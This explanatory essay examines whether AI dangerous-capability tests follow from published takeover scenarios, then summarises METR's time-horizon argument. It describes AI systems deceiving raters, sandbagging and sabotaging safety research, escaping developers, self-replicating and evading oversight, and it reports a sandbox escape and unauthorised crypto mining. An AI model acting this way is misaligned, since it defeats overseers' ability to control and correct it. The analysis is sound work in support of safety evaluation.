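# Do Dangerous Capability Evaluations Follow from Explicit Models of How AI Takeover Would Happen?

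## Takeover models, capability evaluations and what links them

AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain so much power over humans that humans cannot take it back. Several researchers have published step-by-step accounts of how that could happen. AI companies, governments and nonprofits test new models for skills that could contribute to severe harm, and some companies promise extra safeguards once a model's results cross a certain threshold. Evaluators could derive their tests from these accounts by identifying what an AI would need to be able to do at each step and testing for it. It is not obvious how far they do this, partly because of the terms involved.

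### Basic terms

Takeover is the extreme end of a wider category, loss of control. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Others use it much more loosely, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety group Apollo Research, found no consensus among existing definitions, even on whether the loss must be permanent. They propose three degrees: "deviation" for harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that they can contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control for permanent outcomes such as human extinction.

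Whether an event counts as loss of control depends on the definition. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Carter Musheno recounts the case in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Nobody would call the incident a takeover, but it was loss of control under a US Senate bill quoted by Stix and colleagues, which covers any system operating beyond the scope its operators intended. Under the definition in Bengio and colleagues, it would qualify only if regaining control had been extremely costly or impossible.

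The Hugging Face case at least belongs to the active kind of loss of control, in which an AI system works against the people trying to steer or stop it. In the passive kind, people hand control over. For instance, competing firms might let AI systems make their investment decisions until no employee can follow the reasoning well enough to resume control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) set the passive kind aside in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, and Bengio and colleagues mostly do the same in their chapter on loss of control. Capability tests are less useful for the passive kind because so much depends on what humans choose to delegate.

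A threat model is an explicit account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and what each step requires. One example is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It describes AI agents outside human control that earn money, acquire AI hardware and multiply until they match thousands or millions of human workers. It estimates that such agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market in business email compromise, a scam in which the fraudster poses as a trusted contact to extract payments.

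A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would contribute to severe harm. Musheno offers a useful criterion, which is that a skill is dangerous only if it removes or substantially loosens an obstacle between an actor and a plausible harm. On that view, no one can judge a skill in isolation. For example, writing a convincing business email is ordinary office work, but in METR's threat model it is also a source of revenue.

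Propensity is how inclined a model is to use a capability in a given way. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an agent that attempted unauthorised cryptocurrency mining while a team affiliated with Alibaba was training it. The attempt surprised the team, so it is evidence about propensity, whereas success at mining on their instructions would have been evidence of capability only. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives evidence of a capability without evidence of the propensity to use it. Models did increasingly well at self-copying tasks when testers assigned them, but the institute had no evidence of any model trying to copy itself spontaneously.

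Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for loss of control: capability, propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the system an opportunity. For example, a customer service chatbot has fewer ways of copying itself than an agent with access to cloud computers. A dangerous capability evaluation addresses only capability.

### Where the tests came from

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) is the standard early statement of the idea. It argued that developers should test separately for dangerous capabilities and for the propensity to apply them harmfully, and it listed nine such capabilities. Its 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes.

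| Capability | What it could include |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems, and evading detection once inside |
| Deception | Making false statements believable, predicting the effect of a lie, impersonating a human |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting people's beliefs and getting them to do things they otherwise would not |
| Political strategy | Planning how an actor could gain and use influence in a setting with many other actors |
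| Weapons acquisition | Gaining access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles |
| AI development | Building new AI systems, or adapting existing ones to perform better on risky tasks |
| Situational awareness | Telling training, testing and deployment apart, and knowing facts about itself and its surroundings |
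| Self-proliferation | Breaking out of its environment, earning money, buying cloud computing and running other AI systems |

Shevlane and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive. They justify most entries by their general usefulness for exerting influence or threatening security, and a few, such as situational awareness, by their usefulness for evading oversight. They do not work through a takeover to identify what each stage requires, and only the self-proliferation entry reads like a short sequence of steps. They do, however, recommend that a portfolio of evaluations cover as many plausible threat models as possible.

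Tests for some of the nine were already under way. OpenAI had examined GPT-4's skill in cybersecurity operations, and Google DeepMind was working on evaluations of manipulation. ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center team that later became METR, had tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. The team published a fuller version of this work later in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to acquire resources, create copies of oneself and adapt to novel challenges. The team built four simple agents to test for this ability. They chose it partly because once a system has it, setting any limit on what else the system can do may become much harder.

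Later lists differ. Bengio and colleagues name seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, including theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want) and the evasion of oversight, but leave out political strategy and weapons. Uuk and colleagues list eight "properties", including reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in how people score a model), which is at least partly a propensity rather than a capability. Some of the differences arise because Shevlane and colleagues were also concerned with human misuse. But Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that experts do not agree on which combination or level of capabilities loss of control would require.

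### How an agent evaluation works

The simplest way to test a language model is to ask it a question and mark the answer. Testing an agent takes more setup because an agent acts over many steps. Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can rent a server. They wrap the model in a scaffold, software that lets it use tools such as a web browser or a command line. They put the resulting agent in an environment, perhaps an imitation of a cloud provider's website, and give it a task with a defined criterion of success. A grader, which can be a short program, another model or a person, scores the attempt. An evaluation suite is a set of such tasks used together to measure one or more capabilities.

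Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) distinguishes the transcript, the full record of what the agent did, from the outcome, the state of the environment at the end. An agent may report that it has rented a server when no server exists. Grading can also go wrong when the agent does well. Claude Opus 4.5 failed one flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better solution than the task's designers had foreseen. When a strong model scores zero over many attempts, Anthropic's engineers first suspect that the task is broken, rather than that the agent is incapable. A broken task is especially problematic in a safety test because people are inclined to read a zero as good news.

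The same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so evaluators repeat each task. The UK AI Security Institute generally runs each one ten times per model. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. When *p* is 75%, an agent given three attempts has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once and about a 42% chance of succeeding every time.

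Which of these matters for danger depends on what happens when an attempt fails. An agent that can try one cloud provider after another needs to succeed only once. But if a failed attempt alerts a fraud team that then closes the agent's other accounts, the agent needs to succeed on nearly every attempt.

### Four links from a pathway to a threshold

To claim that an evaluation follows from a model of takeover is to claim that four things hold:

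1. A published pathway contains a certain step.
2. The step requires a certain capability, at a certain level.
3. A proxy task, simpler or safer than the real step, stands in for that capability.
4. An argument ties the score on that task to a threshold, the level at which a developer or regulator says that safeguards or other action must follow.

Any one of these can fail while the rest hold. This can happen with the step of renting computing power without a human sponsor (a person who opens the account, proves their identity and pays).

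The step of acquiring hardware comes from METR's threat model, in which rogue agents need hardware but have no legal standing to buy it. METR's researchers first expected this to hold the agents back, but changed their minds after finding many ways in which illicit agents could obtain GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run. The agents therefore need chips, but they don't have to rent them. An evaluator who shows that a model cannot rent a server has ruled out one route, which offers little reassurance until someone has examined the others. Some pathways skip the step, since agents operating secretly inside an AI company would already be running on its computers. Shevlane and colleagues add that a highly capable model might find a route that no one has written down.

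Renting thousands of machines for months while the provider looks for fraud is harder than renting one for an afternoon, and METR's scenario at full scale would need something like the former. The required level of capability also depends on conditions outside the AI model. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still listed identity checks for cloud access among the obstacles models could not reliably get past. In March, according to the press release *New io.net platform allows AI agents to purchase their own computing power* (2026), the GPU network io.net launched a service that lets agents obtain computing power without human intervention. In April, Cloudflare (2026), an internet infrastructure company, began letting agents open accounts and start paid subscriptions on behalf of users.

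Neither announcement shows that an agent with no owner could rent at scale. Cloudflare's agents act for a human customer, and a vendor's press release is weak evidence of how a service would treat a rogue agent. But a step can clearly become easier while the model stays the same, and an evaluator who set the required capability level a year earlier would have set it too high.

No responsible evaluator will let an unsponsored agent operate freely on a real cloud provider, so the tests use proxy tasks. Some of the tasks in Kinniment and colleagues give the agent a cloud account at the start, so they measure whether it can use a server without testing whether it could get the account itself. RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's suite, comes closer, with simplified tasks for passing a financial service's identity checks and for buying computing power. The institute cautions that success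 on these tasks does not guarantee success in a real setting.

Human help also makes results harder to interpret. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* explains that in the first GPT-4 tests, staff assisted the agent when it got stuck for reasons that seemed relatively trivial. They wanted to explore capabilities just beyond the model's reach, which is a sensible aim, but a success with help doesn't mean the same thing as a success without it.

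Uuk and colleagues describe such gaps using terms from earlier work on measurement. Construct validity is whether a task measures the intended property. A mock identity check would lack it if a model could pass because it had memorised similar forms. Content validity is how much of the property the task covers, and a test of opening an account covers little if the agent must also pay and keep the account open. External validity is whether the result carries over to real conditions. They rated 19 studies and found none with high external validity, and they suggest that responsible researchers may be unable to achieve it for the most dangerous properties. That seems right for this step, since the fully realistic test would have an AI deceive a real company.

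A success rate alone is not enough to decide whether an evaluation result should trigger a response. If an agent rents a server in six attempts out of ten, the decision depends on how it would use the server, how many it could get and what consequences the four failures would have had. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60% on a set of 11 RepliBench tasks. Yet the leading models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto the machines and stay there, so a model's average score can pass a threshold even if it still fails at a necessary step. Even an agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent steps would complete the whole sequence only about 13% of the time on a single try, though retries would raise that figure.

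Musheno says that, to make such an argument possible, an evaluator should report the harmful outcome and its threshold, the actor and the actor's existing resources, the bottleneck that the model weakens, and the human and physical constraints that remain. Few evaluators seem to do this for loss of control. Uuk and colleagues complain that many evaluations report performance numbers without linking them to that risk, and Bengio and colleagues list detailed threat modelling among the evidence still missing.

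### Derived, matched and borrowed suites

Designers of a derived suite start from a pathway and write tasks for its steps. RepliBench is a fair example. Its tasks cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and persisting there. But this is a pathway to self-replication, and RepliBench scores provide no evidence for the further claim that replication leads to takeover.

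A matched suite, by contrast, starts with existing tests, which someone then assigns to the requirements of a pathway. Uuk and colleagues did this with published studies, taking eight properties from threat models and then looking for experiments on each. This is a reasonable way to find out what evidence exists. As a way of choosing tests, it has an obvious weakness, because requirements that nobody has studied and steps that are hard to turn into tasks end up with no tests.

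Evaluators also borrow some test suites designed for other purposes. The UK AI Security Institute presents its hacking tests mainly in terms of what people could do with a model, whether to attack systems or to defend them. Finding a software flaw takes much the same skill whether the attacker is a person or a rogue agent, so the scores are relevant to takeover. But a human attacker supplies a target, money, accounts and some judgement about what to do when the model gets stuck. A rogue agent would have to supply these itself, and a test that assumes a human operator may not measure whether it can.

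## What published takeover scenarios say an AI must be able to do

The main published accounts of takeover appeared between 2014 and 2025. Most were written to convince readers that takeover is possible, or to make it easier to picture, and few were written for test designers. Readers often have to infer from the plot what the AI must be able to do.

### Takeover by a superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic account in *Superintelligence* (2014), which has four phases. First, programmers build a "seed AI" that at first depends on them for its improvement. Second, it becomes better than they are at designing AI and repeatedly improves itself. Third, it prepares in secret by hiding its aims, working out a plan, escaping any confinement and gathering resources. Fourth, once it no longer needs secrecy, it acts openly. It may attack people with weapons it has invented,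 or simply start construction projects so large that they destroy the human habitat.

Bostrom names six "superpowers" that such an AI could use: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Different superpowers can sometimes achieve the same goal. A confined AI could escape by persuading its guards to release it or by exploiting a security flaw, and it could buy computing time or steal it. Improving its own intelligence matters most, because an AI that can do this can use that ability to acquire the other five.

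If the self-improvement phase is short, an AI could fail every test of hacking and persuasion shortly before it becomes superhuman at both. The only early warning would be its skill at AI research.

### Human-level AIs in large numbers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the foundation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that takeover does not require superintelligence. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That workforce would equal roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He argued that if those copies shared an aim that conflicted with human interests, they could make or steal money, recruit human allies and build up a base of computers and equipment that people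 could not shut down.

In this account, no single copy needs to be smarter than a capable person, but the copies need to act together and have somewhere safe to run. A tester who examined only one copy would find a competent worker with no superpowers.

Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra focused more on how such AIs could turn against people without anyone noticing. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), a fictional company called Magma trains a model, Alex, on many kinds of computer work and rewards it according to human ratings. The raters make mistakes, so a model that understands them well and sometimes deceives them scores higher than one that is always honest. Magma then has many copies of Alex do research, including on better versions of Alex, until people can no longer follow their work. By then the copies have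 more to gain from seizing control than from continuing to please the people who rate them.

Cotra leaves fairly open how Alex, the AI in her scenario, finally seizes power. She specifies skills it needs earlier, which are planning and an understanding of human psychology and of how its own training works. Alex does not have to steal computers or copy itself, because Magma, the company that trains it, supplies the computers and makes the copies.

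The fictional company turns up again in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems*, an essay that is unusually explicit about requirements. In one of its scenarios, MAGMA has a model run the experiments that should reveal the model's own misalignment, and the model corrupts them. It mislabels the internal features connected with its deception, writes traps that it will later recognise, and adds bugs that make the results look better than they are. In another, a model that works as an assistant throughout the US government obtains secret information and passes it to China. Both scenarios require the same four capabilities:

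- planning, which here means devising a plan that would actually work;
- consistency, so that every copy follows the plan even if the copies cannot exchange messages;
- situational awareness, such as knowing where it is running and when an experiment concerns itself;
- subterfuge, or acting without arousing suspicion, which includes letting many opportunities pass.

Stealing the secrets also takes a little persuasion. Employees who use an assistant all day will sometimes give it things they shouldn't, and the model only has to make that slightly more likely. According to *Catastrophic sabotage*, more intelligent models would pose most of the direct risk of takeover, but the decisive mistake would probably have happened earlier, when models were at around human level.

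### Gaining power inside the developer

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is far more detailed than any of these. It follows a fictional US company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of its AI to speed up research on the next. The scenario has two endings, and AI takes over in the one where the company keeps racing against its Chinese rival. The main steps are these:

1. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.
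2. Agent-4 has goals that its makers did not intend. It recognises tests, deliberately does poor work on the safety research that might expose it, and plans to make its successor, Agent-5, serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Researchers find suggestive evidence of this, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model.
3. Agent-5 wins the committee's trust and then becomes an adviser to most senior officials in the US government.
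4. It reaches an understanding with its Chinese counterpart. Each AI urges its own side to arm, and the two then propose a peace deal under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both.
5. Investors and governments build robot factories under AI direction, which turn out a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In mid-2030 the successor kills almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

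Agent-4 never tries to escape from its datacentre. It has little reason to, because looking trustworthy gets it computing power, responsibility and the job of designing its successor.

The story includes a dangerous capability evaluation. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that an earlier model, Agent-2, might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself there and avoid detection. The company decides not to release the model publicly but keeps using it for AI research. The takeover then happens through AI research, without self-replication, so although the danger the team tested for was real, they learned very little from the evaluation about how the takeover would happen.

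*AI 2027* says its story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics, lobbying and charisma as a typical corporate lobbyist. Many important people in the story already want to believe that the AI is safe, and the rivalry with China gives them another reason to go ahead. An evaluation threshold set at superhuman persuasion would therefore be far too high for this pathway.

### Escaping from the developer

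In other accounts the AI leaves the company that built it. *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025), by the safety researcher Joshua Clymer, combines both routes. The AI subverts the company's security and operates there without supervision (a rogue deployment), and it also sends copies of itself to outside computers. Later it helps bring about a war between the United States and China and releases engineered organisms that kill most people.

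Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a similar story in the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI, Sable, hides its intentions from its developer, copies itself out of the developer's systems, obtains money and works through people, some of whom do not know who they are working for. It then spreads a virus that causes cancer, and people desperate for treatments give AI more and more computing power.

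An AI that escapes must meet requirements that Agent-4 did not face. It must defeat the developer's security, find money and machines, install itself and keep running. METR's rogue replication model, which begins with agents already outside human control, includes most of these requirements. After escaping, the AI no longer has to fool the people who know it best and inspect its work every day, but it still has to hide from everyone else.

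This kind of escape can be described in stages, as cybersecurity defenders describe attacks. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue, lists the techniques that intruders use at each stage. A loss-of-control threat matrix from 2026 applies this method to a rogue AI agent, treating it like a disloyal employee. The matrix's six stages are discovery (learning about its surroundings), evasion of defences, acquisition of resources, exfiltration (copying its weights or other data out), replication, and persistence.

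The matrix's entries are much closer to testable tasks than anything in the stories. Under discovery, for example, the agent searches its environment for stray passwords and access keys, and an evaluator could set up a test of this in an afternoon. But the matrix ends with copies of the agent running securely on computers that nobody monitors. Like RepliBench, it does not cover how the agent would get from there to power over humans.

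### Killing everyone and taking control

Several of these stories end with human extinction, which is harder to achieve than takeover. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, published a study of how hard it would be. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove this by considering three means of killing.

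Some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in existence. Pathogens are more worrying. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave over 800,000 alive, but a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much more potent greenhouse gases would make the planet uninhabitable.

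The team concluded that an AI would need four things, and that its attempt would fail if any were missing:

- an objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing;
- the ability to keep operating once there are no people to support it.

Vermeer describes all four as capabilities, but the objective is a propensity. It is also more specific than the motives in most of the stories. Bostrom's AI might wipe people out as a side effect of construction, and the AI in *AI 2027* kills them because they are in the way. But RAND's researchers write, in a passage quoted by The Sociable, that extinction by any of the three means would be implausible unless an actor intended it.

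The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had studied the wrong event. The group pointed out that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that had gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to do anything else.

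The general point is right, and it matters for testing because an AI that rules over living people can have them run the power stations, so it would not need RAND's fourth item. But the Dutch example makes the argument look stronger than it is. The bombing worked because a German army had already invaded and could back up the threat. An AI without an army would need some other way to make resistance look hopeless, or enough people willing to act for it. The Existential Risk Observatory's reply suggests the second option, since an AI with stolen money could hire people.

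### The accounts compared

In the table, "needed" means the takeover as written would fail without the capability. "Helps" means the AI uses the capability, or could, but has alternatives. "Given" means people give the capability to the AI, and a dash means it plays no clear part. Some entries are debatable, particularly for Cotra and RAND, who describe conditions more than events.

| Capability | Bostrom | Karnofsky | Cotra | *AI 2027* | Clymer | Yudkowsky and Soares | RAND |
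|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Helps | Needed | Given | Given | Helps | Needed | – |
| Replication and persistence | Helps | Needed | Given | Given | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Coordination | – | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | – |
| Concealment | Needed | Helps | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| AI research | Needed | – | Needed | Needed | Needed | Helps | – |
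| Hacking | Helps | Helps | – | Helps | Needed | Needed | Helps |
| Persuasion | Helps | Helps | Helps | Needed | Helps | Needed | Needed |
| Strategy | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed | – |
| Physical force | Needed | Needed | – | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Concealment is the most common requirement. In every scenario, people would intervene if they understood early enough what was happening, so the AI must hide either its aims or its actions until intervention no longer works. Strategic planning and some form of physical force are each required nearly as often, though the AI may get that force by directing human factories and armies.

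The scenarios differ most on resources and replication. An AI that escapes must obtain both itself, while one that gains power inside its developer is given them as a normal part of its work. A model's failure on every test of self-copying is therefore good evidence against the escape scenarios but almost no evidence against Cotra's scenario or *AI 2027*. Failure on tests of AI research skill is roughly the reverse, since an escaped AI could manage without that skill for some time. METR has argued that takeover requires at least one of two precursor capabilities. If that is correct, evaluators would not need to test everything in the table.

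The accounts also differ on whether there is one AI or many. Bostrom mostly imagines a single system. In all the later stories, copies of a model have to work together, and in *AI 2027* two rival AIs with different goals also make a deal. The AI Futures Project's follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), drops the assumption of a dominant company and has three US developers only a month apart. An AI's ability to make deals with other AIs, or to turn people against them, presumably matters more when it has more rivals.

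In the capability table of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues list agentic capabilities (acting autonomously, delegating and pursuing long-term goals despite obstacles), deception, theory of mind, situational awareness, oversight evasion, persuasion, and autonomous replication and adaptation. They define all seven by a system's observable behavior, without assuming inner experience, which makes the list convenient for testers. Four of the seven concern misleading people or knowing what they are doing, which fits the stories' emphasis on concealment.

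The list omits AI research, hacking and physical force. In the surrounding text, Bengio and colleagues do describe hacking as a way to stop people from regaining control and automated AI research as something that could speed up a loss of control. Leaving out physical force is easier to justify, since an AI that nobody can switch off is out of control even if it has no power over anyone.

They also remark, more importantly for test design, that an AI would have to use several capabilities in combination, in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. All the stories have this feature. Agent-5, for example, has to lobby in a way that conceals its goals, and an evaluator who scores lobbying and concealment separately will not learn whether a model can do both at once.

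### How much of each capability

The accounts are mostly vague about how capable an AI must be. Bostrom's superpowers lie somewhere far above human ability. Karnofsky's AIs match humans, but he does not say at which jobs. Stix and colleagues found the same split among definitions of loss of control. Some researchers tie it explicitly to superintelligence, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", without specifying a level.

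*AI 2027* is the exception, at least for AI research. It defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply, and a "superhuman AI researcher" as the equivalent for all the intellectual work in AI research. For each, it also estimates the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress. The factor is about 4 when the superhuman coder arrives, meaning that a company achieves in one week what would otherwise take four, and about 25 for the superhuman AI researcher. An evaluator could try to measure these things. For persuasion, *AI 2027* gives only the comparison with a lobbyist, and for concealment it gives no scale.

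The lack of numbers is partly the authors' choice, but there may be no fixed numbers to give. How persuasive an AI must be depends on how much its audience already wants to agree, and how well it must hide depends on who is looking. Karnofsky's argument implies that the more copies of an AI there are, the less skill each one needs.

Researchers who have tried to quantify whole pathways have run into the same problem. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered the standard technique of splitting a threat into steps, estimating the probability of each and combining the estimates. It works reasonably well for cyberattacks carried out by people, where MITRE ATT&CK supplies the steps and decades of incidents provide data. For loss of control, they found no established way to divide the pathways into steps, no catastrophic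 cases to count and no mature tests of propensity. Stix and colleagues decline to propose capability thresholds and focus on what people can decide directly, such as where to deploy a system and which permissions to give it. That is sensible advice for a government, but it doesn't help an evaluator decide what score is too high.

### A route that needs no hostile capability

In all the accounts so far, one or more AIs work against people. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a different route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They start from the idea that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot function without humans. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives ordinary people some power even where their formal rights are weak.

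If AI can do the work more cheaply, firms and ministries have a reason to replace people, and those that refuse may lose out to those that do. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less need to keep its citizens content. Changes in one sphere also affect others. Companies that no longer depend on workers can lobby for laws that suit them, and a culture produced largely by AI may make the arrangement seem normal. Humans could eventually lose the ability to change course even if no AI deceives anyone, hacks anything or seeks power.

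This is passive loss of control on the largest scale, and Stix and colleagues leave it out of their classification because it is so uncertain. The main doubt is whether people would let it happen when they would still have votes, laws and armies for much of the process. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that these protections also depend on human participation and would weaken as it declined.

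Capability tests are still somewhat relevant, since AI has to be good enough at ordinary jobs to displace the people who do them. But developers are trying to build that capability and customers are paying for it, so a threshold on it would limit useful AI. A model could also pass every test of deception, hacking and self-copying and still contribute as much to disempowerment as any other. No test of a single model can measure the society-wide quantities to watch, such as how much of a country's income still goes to human labour or how many government decisions a person actually reviews.

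Carlucci and colleagues describe a smaller version of the problem within AI companies. They examined how a generic developer that uses AI agents to write its code could lose control of them without any dramatic failure. Reviewers may come to trust the agents too much, and security policies may drift a little with each exception. A monitoring system that reports after 30 minutes may be too slow for an agent that acts in seconds. These are weaknesses in the organisation rather than the model, so the researchers recommend analysing both.

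The two kinds of takeover can be hard to tell apart. In *AI 2027*, people voluntarily give Agent-5 most of the power that it later uses against them. Until 2029, an observer who did not know the AI's goals would have trouble distinguishing this scenario from gradual disempowerment.

### Illustrations or predictions

An obvious objection is that the scenarios are fiction. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but less probable. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. On this view, an evaluator who builds tests around a particular plot is preparing for something that almost certainly won't occur.

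Clymer says that part of his job is to consider what could go wrong, and he offers his story for that purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares say their ending is much easier to predict than the path to it, just as anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will play. They expect a real superintelligence to find a better plan than the one they gave Sable.

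If the actual path is unpredictable, as this defence holds, test designers can't predict which capabilities it will require, beyond very high general intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that, since they want to stop the development of superintelligence and have little interest in measuring how close it is. But a company that wants to keep building while it tests needs to know which capabilities to test for.

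In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors state a more ambitious goal, predictive accuracy, and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They also use the chess comparison, but to warn that in their later chapters they have to guess the strategy of a player much better than themselves. They say they are not particularly attached to their storyline, and they offered prizes for the best alternatives. They think writing a concrete scenario forces an author to notice questions that an abstract argument would let them skip.

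*AI 2027* gave dates and figures, so some of its predictions can be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on the measures they had forecast was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimates for Anthropic to calculate that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had predicted for five months later. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

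That is a good record for such an unusual forecast, but it covers only the scenario's opening steps, which concern how fast AI improves and how much AI contributes to the research. It provides no evidence on whether an AI would then deceive its developer, win over a government or make a deal with a rival, the steps that turn rapid progress into a takeover.

A capability is worth testing if many different routes to takeover require it, even if each complete story is improbable. Concealment easily meets this standard. But the routes are not independent. Karnofsky and Cotra worked at the same foundation, *Catastrophic sabotage* uses the same fictional company as Cotra, and Clymer's story and *AI 2027* both move from a US–China confrontation to an engineered plague. Writers who have read one another tend to agree about what an AI needs and to overlook the same things.

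## The argument that takeover needs one of two precursor capabilities

All seven takeover accounts in the previous section's table require an AI that can do AI research or one that can replicate and stay in operation, and some require both. Showing that a model is far from both abilities would therefore be good evidence against all seven. METR tried to show this for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, and that November it set out the reasoning in a report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. Its argument is probably the most explicit published derivation of a capability test from takeover risk.

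METR calls the two abilities precursors:

- AI research automation means that AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without it, or otherwise causes a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster.
- Rogue replication means that AI systems can acquire and keep the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and can evade attempts to shut them down.

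METR does not number its premises, but they are roughly these:

1. If AI systems lack both precursors, the risk of takeover is low.
2. A model's time horizon on software tasks is a rough upper limit on how well it handles long, complicated work in the real world.
3. If past trends continue, no OpenAI model will have a time horizon above 20 hours in the next six months.
4. A model with a horizon below 20 hours is very unlikely to have either precursor.

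METR concludes that the risk of takeover by OpenAI's models over those six months is very low, unless an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power breaks the trend.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of tasks it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. METR introduced the metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

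Evaluators start with a suite of tasks. METR's suite for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 170. Ninety came from HCAST, which covers software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. A few were demanding AI research problems from RE-Bench, and the rest were very short tasks that help measure models from before 2023.

Next, METR finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For tasks without a reliable time, it mostly uses an expert's estimate. The model then attempts each task several times. Each attempt passes or fails, and cheating counts as failure.

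Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The formula that METR gives in a note of March 2026 amounts to this:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half), and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR picks the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

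GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about half an hour, which implies a *β* of about 0.8. With those values, the formula gives the model roughly a one-in-six chance of completing a 20-hour task.

A horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and models usually finish them much faster, so it is not the length of time a model can work alone. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task.

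### From a score to a judgement of low risk

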